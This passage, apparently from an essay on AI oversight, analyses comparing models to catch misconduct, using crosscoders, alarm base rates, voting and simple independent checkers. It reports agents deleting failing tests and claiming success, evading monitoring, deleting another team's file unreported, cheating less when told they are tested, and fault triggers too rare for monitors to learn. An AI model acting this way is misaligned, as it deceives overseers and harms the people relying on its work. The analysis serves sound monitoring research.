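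A crosscoder learns only from the text it processes. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained theirs on 100 million pairs of activations, with about one pair per token of text. If a trigger occurs in one prompt in a million and a prompt has about 100 tokens, the trigger would appear about once in that text. The crosscoder could hardly learn a feature from a single example. They also classify a feature as dead if it stays inactive for 10 million tokens in a row, so an auditor who ignored dead features would probably discard the trigger's feature even if the crosscoder learned it.

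A fault may also involve no new feature. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that fine-tuning created from an existing one that now activates on different text. A base model's training data contains many descriptions of tests, so the model probably has features for them already. If further training made it behave well only when those features are active, the change would be in how the model uses them, and a list of features found in only one of the models might not show that change.

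## How much a disagreement or an agreement shows

When faults are rare, most disagreements between two models come from style, sampling noise or borderline judgements, so most of the alarms from a comparison will be false. An overseer can estimate how many are false from three numbers.

### What one alarm is worth

Suppose a company's model does something misaligned in 1 of every 10,000 outputs, and the company compares every output with a second model's. The comparison exposes 56% of the misaligned acts, but the models also disagree on 2% of outputs for reasons unrelated to misalignment. In a million outputs, the comparison exposes 56 of the 100 misaligned acts and raises about 20,000 false alarms, so only about 1 in 360 alarms is real.

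In general, if r is the rate of misaligned acts, c the coverage and d the rate of innocent disagreement:

share of alarms that are real = rc / (rc + (1 − r)d)

A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each alarm needs about 60 hours to find one misaligned act. Even so, an output that raises an alarm is 28 times as likely to be misaligned as one picked at random. A match changes the risk less, lowering it from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 22,000, because the 44 misaligned acts that the comparison misses are among about 980,000 matching outputs.

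These inputs are guesses. The 56% comes from the earlier example of two models judging factual claims, and nobody has measured coverage for misaligned acts. The calculation is more useful for showing which improvements matter. A partner that exposed all 100 acts would raise the share of real alarms only to 1 in 200, because the 20,000 false alarms would remain.

The table shows what happens when the overseer reduces the innocent alarms instead. We assume that a narrower standard cuts innocent disagreement from 2% to 0.1%, that rerunning both models removes 75% of the innocent alarms, and that a second check removes 95% of them. We also assume that the rerun and the second check each remove 10% of the real alarms.

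| Method | Real alarms per million outputs | Innocent alarms per million outputs | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison alone | 56 | 20,000 | 1 in 360 |
| Rerunning each alarm | 50 | 5,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Second check on each alarm | 50 | 1,000 | 1 in 21 |
| Narrower standard | 56 | 1,000 | 1 in 19 |
| Narrower standard and second check | 50 | 50 | 1 in 2 |

A narrower standard can miss misconduct. For example, it might compare only whether the agents edited the tests and ignore every other kind. If half of the misaligned acts fall outside the standard, 28 real alarms remain, and the share of alarms that are real drops to 1 in 37.

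Reruns help only if the misconduct recurs. In Vaid's experiments, agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. If a misaligned act recurred in only 7% of reruns, and the overseer dropped every alarm that did not recur, about four real alarms would remain among 5,000 false ones. That ratio, about 1 in 1,300, is worse than the ratio without reruns. An overseer should keep an alarm about a serious act even if the model behaves well on the rerun.

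The second check could be a model judge. Gabor and colleagues compared their judge with human review and found it highly effective at detecting reward hacking in unambiguous cases. But a judge that tends to approve of the act is a poor filter. One of the Claude judges that Lynch and colleagues tested misjudged 74% of the refusals. A judge that dismissed 74% of the 56 real alarms would leave only 15.

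The result also depends heavily on how common the misconduct is. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of misrepresenting success. In one session, an agent converting a set of tests deleted one that was failing and reported the conversion as complete.

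If 2% of sessions contained misconduct and the other figures stayed the same, more than a third of the alarms would be real. But two agents hardly ever complete a long session in the same way. If innocent differences raised an alarm in half of all sessions, only 1 in 45 alarms would be real. An overseer would do better to compare something specific, such as which tests still exist at the end of the session.

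### What a run of agreement is worth

After n comparisons without a difference, an overseer can be 95% confident that two models differ on less than 3/n of outputs. For 10,000 comparisons, that limit is 0.03%. If the models differ on a share q of outputs, the chance of seeing no difference in n comparisons is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is about 5% when q is 3/n.

Real models differ more often than that, but the same rule applies if reviewers examine every difference and correctly find no misaligned act. The rate of misaligned acts that the comparison can expose is then probably below 3/n.

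The matches put no such limit on the rate of shared faults. Two models that hid their mistakes in the same way in the same 30% of outputs would also match in all 10,000 comparisons. If the overseer knew the coverage c, the upper limit on the rate of one model's misaligned acts would be 3/(cn). With 10,000 comparisons, that is 0.05% at a coverage of 56% and 3% at a coverage of 1%. At zero coverage there is no limit, and the overseer cannot tell from the matches which coverage applies.

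Butler and Finelli explain why more testing does not solve the problem when the required failure rate is very low. Suppose three programs vote, and the system must average less than one failure in a billion hours. Any two programs that fail together can make the vote fail, so each pair's joint failures must stay below the same limit. If failures were independent, engineers could measure how often each program fails and multiply the results. Without independence, they have to measure the joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

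Experiments can't show that programs fail independently at such low rates either. In one example, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two programs fail together once in ten million hours. Engineers who tested the system for 100 years would have about a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

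Engineers also can't show that a program is reliable enough for life-critical use by repairing faults as they find them and extrapolating the drop in its failure rate. Butler and Finelli considered a program whose failure rate had dropped from 98% to 0.08% of inputs after a series of repairs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove about 17 bugs to make it that reliable. Finding the last one would take 42 years, even with tests running a thousand times as fast as real use.

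If two models each misbehave on one task in 1,000 and their misconduct is independent, both will misbehave on one task in a million. If it is not independent, the joint rate could be anything from zero to one in 1,000. To show that the joint rate is below one in a million, an overseer would need about 3 million tasks without a joint failure, and would have to judge those tasks by some means other than comparing the two models.

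Butler and Finelli accept that experiments can answer such questions for systems that fail more often. Many current AI agents cheat often enough for testers to measure it.

### What two cheating rates guarantee

Gray Swan averages each model's cheating rate over 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

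In the December 2026 results, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. If an overseer gave both models the same tasks and they cheated at these rates, both would cheat on at most 0.8% of the tasks, and Flash alone would cheat on at least 62.0%. A comparison that reveals cheating when only one model cheats would therefore expose at least 98.7% of Flash's cheating, however correlated the two models' cheating is.

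The comparison is not guaranteed to expose any of Astra's cheating. It exposes none if Flash also cheats on every task where Astra does, and all of it if they never cheat on the same task. If their cheating is unrelated, it exposes about 37%, because Flash behaves honestly on 37% of tasks.

A company that used Astra for its work and Flash as the checker would also get very poor alarms. The models would differ on at least 62% of tasks, and at most one alarm in 80 would concern Astra's cheating, while the rest would concern Flash's.

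These calculations take the published rates as exact, but the true rates are uncertain. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, whose published rate is 4.1%, Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. A model may also cheat less when it knows it is in a test. peralice (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* that Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs in a test environment. After peralice added a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The gap between the two releases was therefore 23 percentage points without the line and 46 with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from a single environment.

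### Reviewing, stopping or voting

An overseer who finds a disagreement can send it to a reviewer, stop the system or let a majority decide.

Review suits work that can wait. It is the only one of the three that reveals why the models differ, but it takes more effort as false alarms increase.

Stopping requires a safe state, such as having the signals at red on the railway around Gothenburg. A coding agent has one if it can leave its changes out of the company's main program, but an agent that has moved half of a customer's money may not have one.

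Unnecessary stops can also add up quickly. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps per task and the overseer compares each one. If harmless disagreements occurred on 2% of steps, the system would stop at least once in 64% of tasks.

Voting keeps the system running without a reviewer, which is useful when stopping is dangerous, as it can be for an aircraft in flight. But the majority can overrule the one version that is right. Suppose Astra, Flash and xAI's Grok 4.7 vote on whether to take a forbidden shortcut, and each votes the way it would have acted. Grok cheated in 50.9% of Gray Swan's runs, and its rate and Flash's add up to 113.7%, so they must both vote for the shortcut at least 13.7% of the time. If the three vote independently, the shortcut wins about 32% of the time, whereas Astra alone would have taken it 0.8% of the time.

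Anyone reviewing the same disagreements would have seen Astra's objection. A dissenting vote is often more useful as a reason to review a case than as one of three votes to count.

### Several versions or one better one

A company that can afford three models could instead spend the money on one better model. Les Hatton considered the equivalent choice for software in 1997 and favoured three ordinary versions with a vote. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) summarises his argument. Voting reduces failures by some factor, even if the versions often fail together, and so does spending the same effort on a single version. Hatton thought voting reduced them more, and that its advantage would grow as the required reliability rose.

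Hatton's argument assumes that the gain from voting increases as the individual versions improve. Littlewood and colleagues checked this against two experiments. Among all 27 of Knight and Leveson's programs, a vote of three failed 19 times less often than a single program. Littlewood's group then removed the worst programs one at a time, to imitate a better development process. The gain fell to a factor of 7 after four removals, then rose unevenly to 92 after fifteen, which on the whole supports Hatton.

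NASA's programs showed the opposite when Littlewood and colleagues compared six conditions that differed in which sensors had failed. Voting cut failures by factors of 12 and 64 in the two conditions where a single program failed most often. In the other four, a single program failed on fewer than one input in 2,000, and voting cut failures only by factors of 2 to 5.

Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. They conclude that the trend can go either way and that its direction is very difficult to know in advance. Hatton's recommendation may be right for some systems, but it isn't a general rule. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) reports that Lui Sha reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2001. Sha argued that because time and money are limited, it is almost always better to spend them on one reliable program.

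Sha's advice seems the better starting point for cheating by AI agents, because models currently differ so much in how often they cheat. Replacing Flash with Astra would cut the measured cheating rate by a factor of 78. A majority vote among three models that each cheated independently at Flash's rate would raise the rate from 62.8% to 69%, because when each voter is usually wrong, the majority is wrong more often than a single voter. For a company that already uses the best available model, a second model may still be worth having to find faults for review.

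### Choosing a partner

The best version to compare a model with depends on what the overseer is worried about. If the overseer worries that recent training introduced a fault, the best choice is the version from just before that training, although this comparison won't expose older faults.

If the fault might come from one developer's methods, the overseer needs a model from another developer. This worked well with the Claude judges, but models from different developers can still share faults. In *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, Littlewood and Strigini (2000) reviewed ways to make programs fail differently and found that existing knowledge did not support any strong general recommendation.

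It is safer to measure the coverage. The overseer can collect 100 tasks on which the company's model is known to have misbehaved, give them to each candidate partner and count how often the candidate behaves properly. If a candidate behaves properly on 56 of them, its coverage on such tasks is probably between 46% and 66%. That estimate could be too high for faults in general, because the ones people have already found may be easier to expose than the rest.

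A second model is unlikely to reveal a fault that the whole field may share. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Without any instruction against cheating, all but one of the models cheated, and 37.1% of all passes involved cheating. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, while others read files that contained the answer. Even under the strictest instructions against cheating, eight models still passed some tasks that way. Comparing two of these models would often have shown only that both passed.

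Kouremetis found this by auditing all 1,518 records individually. The post says that NIST, the US standards agency, had earlier found cheating in 0.3% of records for the same benchmark. The models and conditions differed, which may explain part of the gap. NIST also warns that its figures come from an automated review that could have missed cases.

### When an independent reference is worth more

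Pairing a model with a simple program that checks one property can work better than pairing it with another model. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, analysed systems that pair a complex channel with one simple enough that it may never fail. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, and its backup is a much simpler hard-wired system.

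Let pA be the probability that the complex channel fails on a given demand, and pB the probability that the simple one has any fault at all. The system fails only if both channels fail, and the simple channel can fail only if it has a fault. Whether it has one doesn't depend on which demand arrives. So:

P(both fail) ≤ pA × pB

If pA is one in 1,000 and pB is one in 100, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. Engineers could not multiply the failure probabilities of two ordinary programs like this. They still have to justify their estimate of pB, for example with a formal proof, and Littlewood and Rushby note that the engineers' beliefs about the two probabilities may not be independent.

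For a coding agent, the simple channel could be a program that compares the test files before and after the agent's work. If the agent edits tests on one task in 1,000, and there is a 1% chance that the program has a flaw, edited tests go undetected on at most one task in 100,000. This limit doesn't cover other ways of cheating. Efroni extends this kind of check by planting hacks in the tasks and having a program detect when an agent uses them, but this too covers only the planted hacks.

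When nobody can specify a fault exactly, the overseer needs people to judge a sample of outputs. The sample can also calibrate an automated check. To estimate how many cases its cheating monitor missed, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the monitor on examples that people had identified. AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

Suppose a company's reviewers can read 3,000 outputs a month. In the example of 1 misaligned act per 10,000 outputs, 3,000 alarms would contain about eight such acts, while 3,000 randomly chosen outputs would probably contain none. Reading the alarms is therefore the better way to find faults that the partner doesn't share. But if the reviewers read 3,000 random outputs and find nothing wrong, the company can be 95% confident that its model misbehaves in fewer than one output in 1,000. This limit covers even faults that every available model shares,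 provided the reviewers would recognise them. Adding more models to the comparison could not establish such a limit.
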